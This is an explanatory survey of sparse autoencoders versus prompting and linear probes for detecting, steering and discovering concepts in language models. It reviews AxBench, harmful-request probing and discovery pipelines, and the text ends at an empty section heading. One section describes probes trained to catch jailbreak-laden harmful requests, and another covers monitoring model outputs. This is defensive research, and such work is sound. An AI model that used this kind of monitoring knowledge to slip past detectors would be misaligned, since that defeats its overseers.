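# Sparse autoencoders versus simple prompting for finding concepts and behaviours in language models

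## What is being compared, and why the question arose

Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. Each number tends to be nonzero for one recognisable kind of text, such as mentions of dogs or passages in Arabic, so researchers use SAEs to find out what a model is doing or what a large collection of text contains. Prompting is simpler, because anyone can give a language model a set of texts and ask what they have in common or how they differ from another set. Researchers who study the insides of these models disagree about how often an SAE finds something that prompting would miss.

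The two methods sometimes find the same thing. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 real user prompts to two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model: the stable version and a preview released in September 2025. They then compared the answers in two ways. A language model that read the answers in pairs found that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The SAE method found that the preview uses more Markdown table syntax, specifically the pipe and hyphen characters. Both findings describe the same change, because Markdown, a plain-text notation, uses pipes and hyphens to draw tables. Tables did become more common, appearing in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's.

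### Activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. This list is the model's activation at that token and layer. A researcher who has the model's files can read all of these activations. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in the network at once, and silence or stimulate any of them.

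It is hard to know what the numbers mean. The natural unit to look at is the single neuron, one position in the list, but neurons respond to more than one subject. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is called superposition. A model has to represent far more properties of text than it has neurons. On this hypothesis, it represents each property as a direction, meaning a particular combination of many neurons, and fits in more directions than neurons by letting them overlap slightly. The overlaps do little harm because any one passage has only a few of the properties. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) started from the same idea.

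If the hypothesis is right, an activation $x$ is roughly a weighted sum:

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Here each $d_i$ is a direction, the weight $f_i$ is how strongly the matching property is present, and $b$ is a constant offset. Nobody knows the directions or the weights in advance, and because there are more directions than numbers in $x$, infinitely many combinations would fit. Requiring almost all the weights to be zero makes the problem solvable.

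### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE learns the directions and the weights together. It has two parts, and in the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix of learned numbers, and ReLU then sets every negative result to zero. The output $z$ has many more entries than $x$. The second line is the decoder, which approximates the activation from $z$ alone. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one of the directions $d_i$ above, and the entries of $z$ are the weights.

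Training adjusts the matrices and offsets over a very large number of recorded activations (8 billion, for Bricken and colleagues) so as to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, which penalizes active entries, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, a $z$ longer than $x$ could copy the activation perfectly by spreading it over thousands of entries, which wouldn't help anyone understand it.

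The penalty has a side effect. It charges for size as well as for being active, so it drags every active entry towards zero, including the ones that ought to be large. Gao and colleagues therefore use a variant called TopK:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the researcher chooses the number of active entries directly instead of tuning $\lambda$ to get it.

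Each entry of $z$ is called a latent. (Many papers say "feature", and some confusingly use that word for the property as well as the number.) A latent is active on some text and inactive on the rest. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained an SAE with about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token. About 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Researchers call these dead latents, and they are a common problem. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4.

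The loss rewards accurate rebuilding from few parts and has no term for meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats the recovery of any particular underlying structure as a separate matter that needs its own test. The rebuilding is also incomplete. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, which could leave up to 35% unexplained. The set of latents also depends partly on the random starting values used in training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in those values. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of the model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents turned up across the different runs. The paper concludes that an SAE gives a useful way of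 dividing up the activations, but not a definitive inventory of what the model represents. A model may therefore represent a concept even if no latent matches it.

### Labels

The latents in a newly trained SAE have numbers but no names, and there are too many for people to name by hand. Researchers therefore have a language model write a latent label, a short description of the text on which a latent is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the model 40 extracts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens emphasised.

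Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapt it in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They show a model ten texts on which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and ten on which it is inactive. They ask for the most specific and concise property that the first ten share and the second ten lack. They also tell the model to look at the words before each marked token, because an activation reflects all the text up to that point and the marked word may be only the end of the pattern.

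Labels also need to be tested on examples that leave the unit silent. Gao and colleagues describe a case from earlier work in which a unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well because it fitted every active example. Only a text that contains "stop" but leaves the unit silent would show that the label is too broad. *DECODE* (2026) includes this check in its scoring by giving a second language model the label and a mixture of texts, and asking it which of them activate the latent. A label that has not passed such a test is a guess about what the latent responds to. Some of these guesses are poor, and SAE users rely on them to interpret the latents.

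### Prompting baselines and LLM judges

A prompting baseline finds concepts only by giving a language model text and instructions, without using activations. For a single question, the prompt can be one line long ("does this text mention dogs?"). Comparing two models takes more steps. Kempf and colleagues give a language model each prompt with both models' answers and ask it to list the differences. They group the thousands of descriptions using an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector so that similar sentences lie near each other, then have the language model summarize each group in a sentence. This still counts as prompting because the embedding model only sorts descriptions that a prompted model has already written.

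Besides prompting, another simple alternative to an SAE is a linear probe. This is a basic classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, using examples that people have labelled as having or lacking some property. A probe takes little compute and often works very well, but it requires access to the activations, and researchers must specify the property in advance.

Findings have to be checked, however they were produced. Each is a hypothesis, such as "the preview uses more tables than the stable version", that new text can support or contradict. Checking dozens of these against hundreds of answers is tedious, so researchers use a large language model (LLM) as a judge. In Kempf and colleagues' study, the judge is given a hypothesis, a user's prompt and the two answers, and replies that one answer fits the hypothesis better or that neither does. It isn't told which model the hypothesis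 favours, and the answers are in random order because a judge can be biased towards the first one. Jiang and colleagues have their judge check every answer for the property the hypothesis describes, and then they compare how often it appears in each set.

### Where the two methods actually differ

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) pipelines also involve a lot of prompting, so "SAE against language model" is a misleading description of the comparison. Jiang and colleagues count how often each latent is active in two sets of text and select up to 200 latents whose frequencies differ most. A language model then writes new labels for those latents and condenses the labels into at most ten hypotheses. In Kempf and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote up the findings for both methods and also served as the judge.

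With prompting alone, this model receives whole answers and must pick out what is worth mentioning, whereas with an SAE it receives candidates already selected by a count over all the answers and has to put them into words. This difference probably explains the wording in the Gemini case, since a model that sees text with the pipes and hyphens marked is likely to write about them.

In that case, Kempf and colleagues could not apply an SAE to Gemini itself, because Google does not release the model's weights. They instead passed Gemini's answers through Llama 3.3 70B, for which a public SAE exists. A model used this way is called a reader model. The activations come from Llama as it reads Gemini's text, so they can reveal only what is visible in that text. This makes the comparison equal, since both methods start from the same words. An SAE applied to the model under study, however, might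 detect something that the model never writes down.

### Known concepts and discovery

Researchers use SAEs and prompting for two purposes. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from failing to distinguish between these purposes.

In a known-concept task, someone names a concept in advance, and the method has to detect or produce it. One example is deciding whether a given name belongs to a basketball player. Another is steering, which means pushing a model's output toward a chosen concept, such as making its answers mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

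In a discovery task, the goal is to find the concept that answers a question, such as why some news headlines draw more readers or how the answers of two versions of a model differ. The concept can be a familiar one. Peng and colleagues give the example of surprise, which every researcher understands but might not have thought of as a predictor of clicks on a headline.

The same concept can be a target for discovery or detection. The hard part of finding that the Gemini preview uses more tables is thinking of tables in the first place. Once somebody suspects the difference, a short script that searches for table syntax will settle the question without an SAE or a language model. Discovery tasks are also harder to score than detection tasks, because they usually have no right answers to score against, and nobody can say for certain what is missing from a list of discovered differences.

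### How the question arose

Researchers initially had high hopes for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, took a one-layer model with 512 neurons and split their activity into 4,096 latents that were much easier to interpret. By the middle of 2024 Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues had shown that the method also worked on commercial models. Templeton and colleagues' examples included latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, bugs in code and deception. Comparisons with simpler methods came next, and they were discouraging. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results without SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced in 2025 that they were giving basic SAE research a lower priority after linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful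 requests. Most of those tests used known concepts, and even for these the question is still open, since *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can beat simple baselines at steering. Smith and colleagues still saw promise in SAEs for exploratory work such as finding the causes of odd failures, and much of the interest shifted to such work. Jiang and colleagues reported that SAEs found bigger differences between sets of text than prompting did, at a lower cost. Kempf and colleagues then improved the prompting method and found that the two performed about equally well.

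## Detecting or steering a concept that is already known

Someone who wants to catch insults in a comment section, or make a chatbot talk about baseball, can already name the concept and usually doesn't need an SAE. They can write a prompt using only the name, or train a linear probe if they also have labelled examples and access to the model's activations. SAEs have performed worse than one or both of these methods in most of the large published tests, including one by researchers who very much wanted SAEs to do better.

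### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), the broadest of these tests, compared about a dozen methods on both detection and steering in two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a free collection that Google DeepMind trained on the same models. The 500 concepts came from the published labels of SAE latents, so the SAEs had at least a candidate latent for each one.

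In the detection test, a language model wrote texts with and without a concept, and each method scored every text. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

For steering, each method had to bring the concept into answers to ordinary user instructions. An LLM judge marked every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). AxBench combines the marks with a harmonic mean:

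$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. Any mark of zero makes the whole score zero, so a method gains nothing by making the model repeat "baseball" until it reaches its output limit.

The simplest baseline that uses activations is difference-in-means. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, does the same for texts without it, and subtracts:

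$$w = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

To detect the concept, a researcher measures how far a new activation points along $w$. To steer, they add a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model generates text. Finetuning takes more work, since it trains the model further on answers that contain the concept. LoRA is a form of finetuning that takes less compute because it trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoReFT trains a small correction to the activations. ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues, learns one direction from examples and uses it for both detection and steering.

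Steering with an SAE turns out to be close to difference-in-means. The usual recipe, from Templeton and colleagues, fixes latent $i$ at a chosen value $\alpha$ and keeps the rest of the activation, including the part that the SAE fails to rebuild. Because the decoder is linear, everything else cancels and the new activation is

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_i)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's direction. The model receives a push along a single direction in both cases, and the SAE's only contribution is the choice of direction.

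The table gives AxBench's scores, averaged over two layers of each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent that best fits labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
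| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, no language model | 0.914 | – |

When Wu and colleagues used the SAE latent whose label named the concept, detection was poor. When they used labelled examples to find the best latent, the score rose to 0.917. So a good latent often existed, but it was not the one whose label named the concept. However, anyone with labelled examples could instead train a probe on them, which scored 0.940. A classifier that only counts words did about as well as the better SAE method.

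Labelled examples didn't improve SAE steering, though. More generally, a method that detects a concept well may steer poorly. The linear probe is near the top of the detection column but at the bottom of the steering column. A probe's direction only has to separate two sets of texts, and part of it may cancel out irrelevant variation, so pushing a model along it may not produce the concept.

Prompting steers much better than SAEs, and the gap is wider on the larger model, where prompting scores about 1.07 and the SAEs score below 0.2. Developers train chat models to do what prompts ask, which arguably makes the comparison unfair. When choosing a method, this matters only if prompting is unavailable or the aim is to learn something about the activations.

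### Steering with better latents

In May 2026, Mikkel Jørgensen and Lars Kai Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark published *Steering LLMs?*, a reply to AxBench. They suspected that bad labels and a bad choice of latents had hurt the SAEs' performance, and they replaced both.

Their labels come from people. Users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball", and the researchers collected posts from eleven of its forums. For each latent they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it is active, and counted the latent as detecting a topic when this share passed a threshold. They then looked for latents whose detections agreed with a tag, using a modified F1 score:

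$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the correct detections, false alarms and misses, and $\pi$ is the share of posts that carry the tag. The researchers set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is then about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. This weighting favours latents that are active throughout posts on a topic over those that activate on a passing mention. The researchers dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little apparent effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

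With these latents, steering on several forums reached about 0.6, the score that AxBench reports for LoRA on Gemma-2-9B. The paper's full title includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". The new SAE scores are well above AxBench's figures for SAEs, difference-in-means and linear probes, but below those for LoReFT and, as Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge, prompting.

Even the tie with LoRA rests on an indirect comparison, because the researchers copied LoRA's score from AxBench, where it was tested on different concepts, and didn't run it on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting's score also rose on the tags, which suggests that "baseball" is an easier target than a typical latent label. But easier concepts don't explain the SAEs' whole gain, since on the concept score alone they nearly caught up with prompting, while randomly chosen latents with their published labels remained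 far behind. The researchers also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas they say AxBench used one strength throughout.

The larger problem is that a practitioner starts with a concept and hopes that the SAE has a latent for it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with all the latents and all the tags and kept the pairs that fitted best. Their result shows how well good latents steer, but not how often a concept chosen in advance will have a good latent. They also failed to steer a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, well with its public SAEs.

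In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's sample answers, a model with a latent for alcohol turned up correctly translated "good evening" into French and added a warning about excessive drinking, which scored 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, it answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero. The judge also made mistakes. It gave no credit for birds to a biography in which Walt Disney "started life as a rather plain, mousey-looking bird". Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it more useful for research than in a product. If turning up a latent reliably makes the model write about baseball, the label "baseball" is probably right.

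### Detection with little or bad data

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which an SAE would help with detection. They expected it to do worse when labelled data are plentiful, because an SAE discards part of the activation. They thought it might do better when data are scarce or faulty, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful latents has less opportunity to learn quirks of its training set.

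The study used 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, it recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token. The SAE probe ranks the latents by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, keeps the top 16 or 128, and fits a logistic regression to those. It was compared with five standard kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks, trained directly on the activations. Because the study didn't test prompting, it measures whether an SAE improves on an ordinary probe but can't show whether either works better than asking a model.

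The scoring simulates a practitioner choosing among several methods. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with the five standard classifiers and once with SAE probes added, to measure how much the SAE probes helped. With plentiful, balanced data, SAE probes had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score.

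The researchers then made the task harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the labels. They also tested probes on data unlike the training data, such as texts translated into another language. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions.

A latent with the description "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC on the French translations was only 0.64. It responded to the English words and not to the French ones at all, which is not apparent from its description.

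Several of the SAEs' apparent successes shrank or disappeared on closer testing. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but only because Kantamneni and Engels had taken the best test score after the fact. When they had to choose a method from validation data, they couldn't reliably pick the winner. SAE probes that used only a text's last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. In a test on 60 of the datasets, taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. Adding a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to reduced the SAEs' share to 8.7%.

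A commenter on that post argued that even a perfect SAE might do worse in this comparison. The study used the same layer for every task, and a concept may have no clean latent at that layer, or may be a mixture of hundreds of them. An SAE probe with 16 latents can't combine as many weak clues as an ordinary probe can. This is a fair reason not to judge from these results whether SAEs divide up activations correctly, but it doesn't make SAE probes more useful for practical tasks such as classifying headlines.

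### Harmful requests

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind focused on one higher-stakes task, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations for harmful and innocent requests. To make the task harder, they included some harmful requests with jailbreaks (text designed to trick a model into complying). They also included innocent requests that looked harmful because they quoted a harmful request and asked only how many words it contained. The final test used requests from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

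An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on unfamiliar requests, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best single latent couldn't separate the training examples. An SAE probe using about 20 latents did well on the training examples and on new requests of the same kind, but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the SAE probe to do better than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests, for the same reason as Kantamneni and colleagues. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

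A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of activations performed worse than one trained on the original activations. Its AUROC was lower by 0.002 on familiar kinds of request and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the information lost in reconstruction mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests.

The team gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of this experiment. They also cited failures elsewhere, including AxBench and attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge, and known faults in SAEs such as missing concepts. The difficulty of finding clear successes seems to have mattered most. The team argued that if SAEs were a big advance, it should have been easier to come up with tasks where they beat simple methods. The team kept SAEs as one tool among others and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

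Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in an exchange posted under the announcement. He expected that a probe restricted to a few latents might do no better than an ordinary one even if the SAE had decomposed the activations perfectly. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs work. A member of the team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that if probes can find it and SAEs can't, this counts against SAEs. Both points seem right, because an SAE could decompose activations well and still be a worse choice than an ordinary probe for detecting harmful intent.

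Marks proposed a different use for SAEs, when someone can name a concept but has no data that isolates it. Suppose that a classifier is meant to guess people's professions from short biographies, but profession and gender always go together in the training data, so no examples separate the two. A researcher with an SAE can read the latent labels, find the latents about gender and switch them off. Marks and his colleagues did this successfully. He concedes that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, which makes the example weaker support for SAEs. The method still makes sense for concepts that no list of words can capture.

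### Cheap monitoring

Peng and colleagues concede that SAEs are becoming more competitive on known concepts, "especially when considering cost and efficiency". They cite *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire worked with the Japanese firm Rakuten to detect personal information, such as names and addresses, in the text that Rakuten's AI agents handle.

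Goodfire reports that probes performed about as well as an LLM judge at a far lower cost, and that SAE probes carried over from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes did. Only the second advantage is specific to SAEs, since all probes save money by reusing activations that the model has already computed. It matters when privacy rules keep real examples out of the training set. However, Smith and colleagues found the reverse with unfamiliar jailbreaks, and Goodfire is reporting on its own product. Goodfire's staff don't present the result as a general rule. The notes to their interview with the podcast Latent Space discuss why SAEs sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations, and include personal information as an example.

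*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) offers some independent support. It compares prompting with several kinds of probe for monitoring a model's outputs. When there is compute to spare for each text, it recommends putting a description of the task before the text and training a probe on the resulting activations. When there isn't, SAE-based probes beat probes on raw activations. So a team that has to check a lot of text with little compute, and already has an SAE for its model, should probably try an SAE probe alongside one on raw activations, but this isn't a good reason to train an SAE from scratch.

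### Is the dividing line between known and unknown concepts?

Peng and colleagues think these results fit a pattern in which SAEs underperform on known-concept tasks but do well on discovery tasks. They conclude that the negative results shouldn't discourage anyone from using SAEs for discovery.

The paper argues that SAEs do worse at detection because a reconstruction contains strictly less information about a token than the original activation, which leaves a classifier less to work with. Prompting works better for steering because chat models are good at following instructions. SAEs are more useful for discovery because they supply a list of specific concepts that is long enough to be useful and short enough to search, which prompting doesn't. Errors also do less harm in discovery because researchers can catch them with a follow-up check. If a latent for "surprise" seems to predict clicks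 on headlines, a researcher can have a language model mark every headline for surprise and check whether the pattern holds. In detection, an unreliable latent gives wrong answers without any such check.

The point about information is correct as mathematics. The latents $z$ are computed from the activation $x$ and nothing else, so for any concept $C$

$$I(C; z) \le I(C; x)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. The same holds for the reconstruction. But it doesn't follow that a classifier trained on $z$ will be worse. Classifiers work by discarding information, and with little training data it can help to have the irrelevant part removed beforehand. Kantamneni and colleagues were hoping for exactly this. Had the SAE probes won, the inequality would have been just as true. What hurts is losing information that is relevant to the task, and that has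 to be measured, as Smith and colleagues did. In AxBench a good deal of the trouble had another cause altogether: detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers stopped trusting the labels, with the same SAEs and the same information.

The inequality also applies to discovery. If an SAE has no latent for a concept, or spreads it over fifty latents, nobody will find it by reading through the list. Checking hypotheses afterwards removes false ones but can't add those that never appeared. So lost information can't explain why SAEs would be bad at one kind of task and good at the other. The argument about errors is better because it applies differently to the two, though it covers only false findings.

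For discovery, Peng and colleagues rely mainly on two examples: HypotheSAEs, a method that beat prompting at finding what predicts an outcome, and an Anthropic study of how a language model plans rhymes and adds numbers, which did not include a comparison with a simpler method. The negative results come from studies in which researchers worked hard to strengthen the baselines. The positive and negative results therefore differ in both the type of task and the strength of the baselines, and either could explain the pattern. Kempf and colleagues' improved prompting method matched an SAE on a discovery task, which suggests that the strength of the baseline matters a lot.

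Some of the negative studies also include small discovery tasks, with mixed results. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed through one latent that a well-known grammar dataset labels many ungrammatical sentences as correct. Through another, they noticed that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing end in a full stop more often. They later found that logistic regression could reveal both problems. Still, Kantamneni and Engels say that the SAE made this considerably easier, and they doubt that logistic regression would work if the telltale pattern were only the second or third most important. Smith and colleagues discovered from a latent for question marks that only their innocent requests included questions. They weren't sure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, without reading through the data.

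Peng and colleagues' claim that SAEs do worse than simpler methods at detecting or steering known concepts is well supported as a rule of thumb. It would be overturned if SAE probes beat well-tuned ordinary probes across many datasets, or if SAE steering beat prompting on concepts chosen before anyone looked at the latents. Peng and colleagues say they don't rule this out, which is reasonable but makes their claim harder to refute. Their claim that SAEs are especially good for discovering unknown concepts is less secure. The negative results give no reason to avoid SAEs for discovery, but they don't show that SAEs are especially good at it. The claim would fail if prompting methods kept finding as many true and useful things in the same texts with similar resources. A cleaner experiment would plant concepts in a body of text and run both methods twice, once with the names of the concepts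 and once without. If Peng and colleagues are right, the SAE should do worse than prompting when the names are given and better when they are not.

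## Building a discovery pipeline from a sparse autoencoder

An SAE produces thousands of numbers for each token of text, but a discovery task needs a few findings in words. Jiang and colleagues turn the numbers into findings mostly by counting. Their pipeline takes two sets of texts, such as two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts, and produces at most ten hypotheses about how the sets differ.

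### From texts to hypotheses

The reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each text, and the SAE converts its activations at layer 50 into 65,536 latents per token. To get one list of numbers for the whole text, the pipeline keeps the highest value that each latent reaches on any token:

$$v_i(d) = \max_{t \in d} z_i(t)$$

Here $z_i(t)$ is the value of latent $i$ at token $t$ of text $d$. The pipeline then computes the share of texts in each set on which the latent is active at all, and subtracts:

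$$p_i(A) = \frac{\text{number of texts in } A \text{ with } v_i > 0}{\text{number of texts in } A}, \qquad \Delta_i = p_i(A) - p_i(B)$$

To compare one model with several others, Jiang and colleagues take each latent's share for that model and subtract the highest share among the others. The difference is large only if the model's share is well above all of theirs.

The pipeline keeps the 200 latents with the largest differences, excluding any difference below three percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a new description of each latent from ten active and ten inactive texts. It then receives all the descriptions together, each with one active and one inactive example and the size of the difference, and merges them into hypotheses. The model is warned that some descriptions are wrong and told to disregard any that don't fit the marked tokens. It must also list the latents that support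 each hypothesis, so a researcher can go back to the texts behind it. The limit of ten hypotheses is adjustable, and Kempf and colleagues raised it to 40 to match the output of their prompting method.

The three-point threshold is low. If two independent samples of 1,000 texts came from the same source, a latent active on half the texts would differ between them by at least three points almost one time in five. Chance alone would not explain large differences, but small ones need checking on new text.

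### A toy example

Suppose models A and B answer the same four questions and the SAE has only three latents. The table gives each latent's highest value in each answer.

| Answer | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, question 1 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A, question 2 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| A, question 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| A, question 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B, question 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| B, question 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
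| B, question 3 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B, question 4 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| **Share of A's answers** | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| **Share of B's answers** | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| **Difference** | +50 | −75 | 0 |

The pipeline keeps latents 1 and 2 and drops latent 3, even though latent 3 has the highest value in the table. A latent that is weakly active on one token counts as much as one that is strongly active throughout.

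Suppose latent 1 was originally labelled "customer service dialogue". In A's answers, the marked tokens are at the ends of questions such as "Do you mean the 2019 edition?", and the inactive answers contain no such questions, so the new label is "asks the user to clarify the request". Latent 2 is active on the vertical bars in tables. The language model then hypothesizes that A asks more clarifying questions and that B uses more tables.

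### Choosing an SAE and a reader model

Researchers can also train an SAE on text embeddings, as the HypotheSAEs method does. Each text then has a single vector, so there is nothing to combine across tokens and less to compute. However, embeddings tend to capture a text's topic and can miss the behaviour it shows. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", an embedding method returned a text about repetitive loops, while their token-level SAE returned a text that kept repeating "de la peur et".

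They also tried to use embeddings to predict whether each latent was active on a text. Some latents were much harder to predict than equally common ones, yet a small check found their labels about as accurate. This suggests the embeddings had lost real properties of the text. A token-level SAE is probably the better choice for comparing the style or behaviour of two models, while embeddings may be enough for topics.

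Using a pretrained SAE saves the work of training one, and it usually comes with labels, but the user must accept its makers' decisions. Jiang and colleagues used one that Goodfire had trained on a million chatbot conversations. They found labels for only 61,521 of its latents, possibly because Goodfire had removed many that concerned harmful content. This would be a serious gap for anyone looking for harmful behaviour. Goodfire's interface also limited them to texts of under 2,048 tokens.

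The reader model can probably be smaller than 70 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues compared a reader of that size with Llama 3.1 8B, using an SAE with the same number of latents. They labelled 100 common latents from a few examples and had a judge decide which of 1,000 texts fitted each label. The larger reader's latents agreed with the judge noticeably better on chat answers from GPT-5, but the two readers did about equally well on biology abstracts and general text.

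In tests with SAEs for Google's small Gemma 2 models, increasing the number of latents improved searches more than moving to a larger model did. An SAE with about 16,000 latents missed some emoji-filled Croatian texts that the researchers had planted in a collection, probably because none of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic". A version with about 65,000 latents found some of the planted patterns, but the results were noisy.

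### Reading answers with or without their prompts

Jiang and colleagues gave the reader model only the answers. Kempf and colleagues gave the reader the prompt followed by the answer, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?" Llama's activations at each token depend on the text before it, so a latent for encouraging harm can be active on a harmless-looking "Yes".

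They still took each latent's maximum over the answer's tokens only. Both models receive the same prompts, so if the prompt's tokens were included, a latent active on them would count for both models and hide any difference between their answers. For example, if a prompt mentions violence and one model discusses it while the other refuses to, a maximum over the whole conversation would record violence for both.

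Including prompts makes sense when both sets of answers respond to the same prompts. If the prompts differ, the latents active in the answers may reflect what the users asked, and the pipeline could report a difference between users as a difference between models.

### Wrong labels

Jiang and colleagues tested the published labels on a known difference by having a language model rewrite 500 chat answers in 13 tones and checking which latents became more common. For the casual rewrites, one top latent was labelled "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns", which is exactly right. For the organised rewrites, a top label was "Q/A transition points in educational content", which is at best a hint. For the imaginative rewrites, one top label described groups gathering to share stories, which a judge found unrelated to the change.

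Bad labels also make other methods look worse than they are. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained a language model to describe latents and had a judge compare its descriptions with automatically written labels. Of the descriptions the judge marked wrong, the researchers traced 43.5% to poor reference labels, 11% to errors by the judge, and only 27% to plain mistakes by the trained model.

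A wrong label is fairly easy to spot because the marked tokens in the active texts don't fit it. Relabelling the latent on the texts under study helps, but ten examples may fit several descriptions. If a wrong label reaches the final list, an LLM judge will often reject the hypothesis, and the researcher will miss the real difference the latent picked up unless another latent covers it.

### Latents that miss cases

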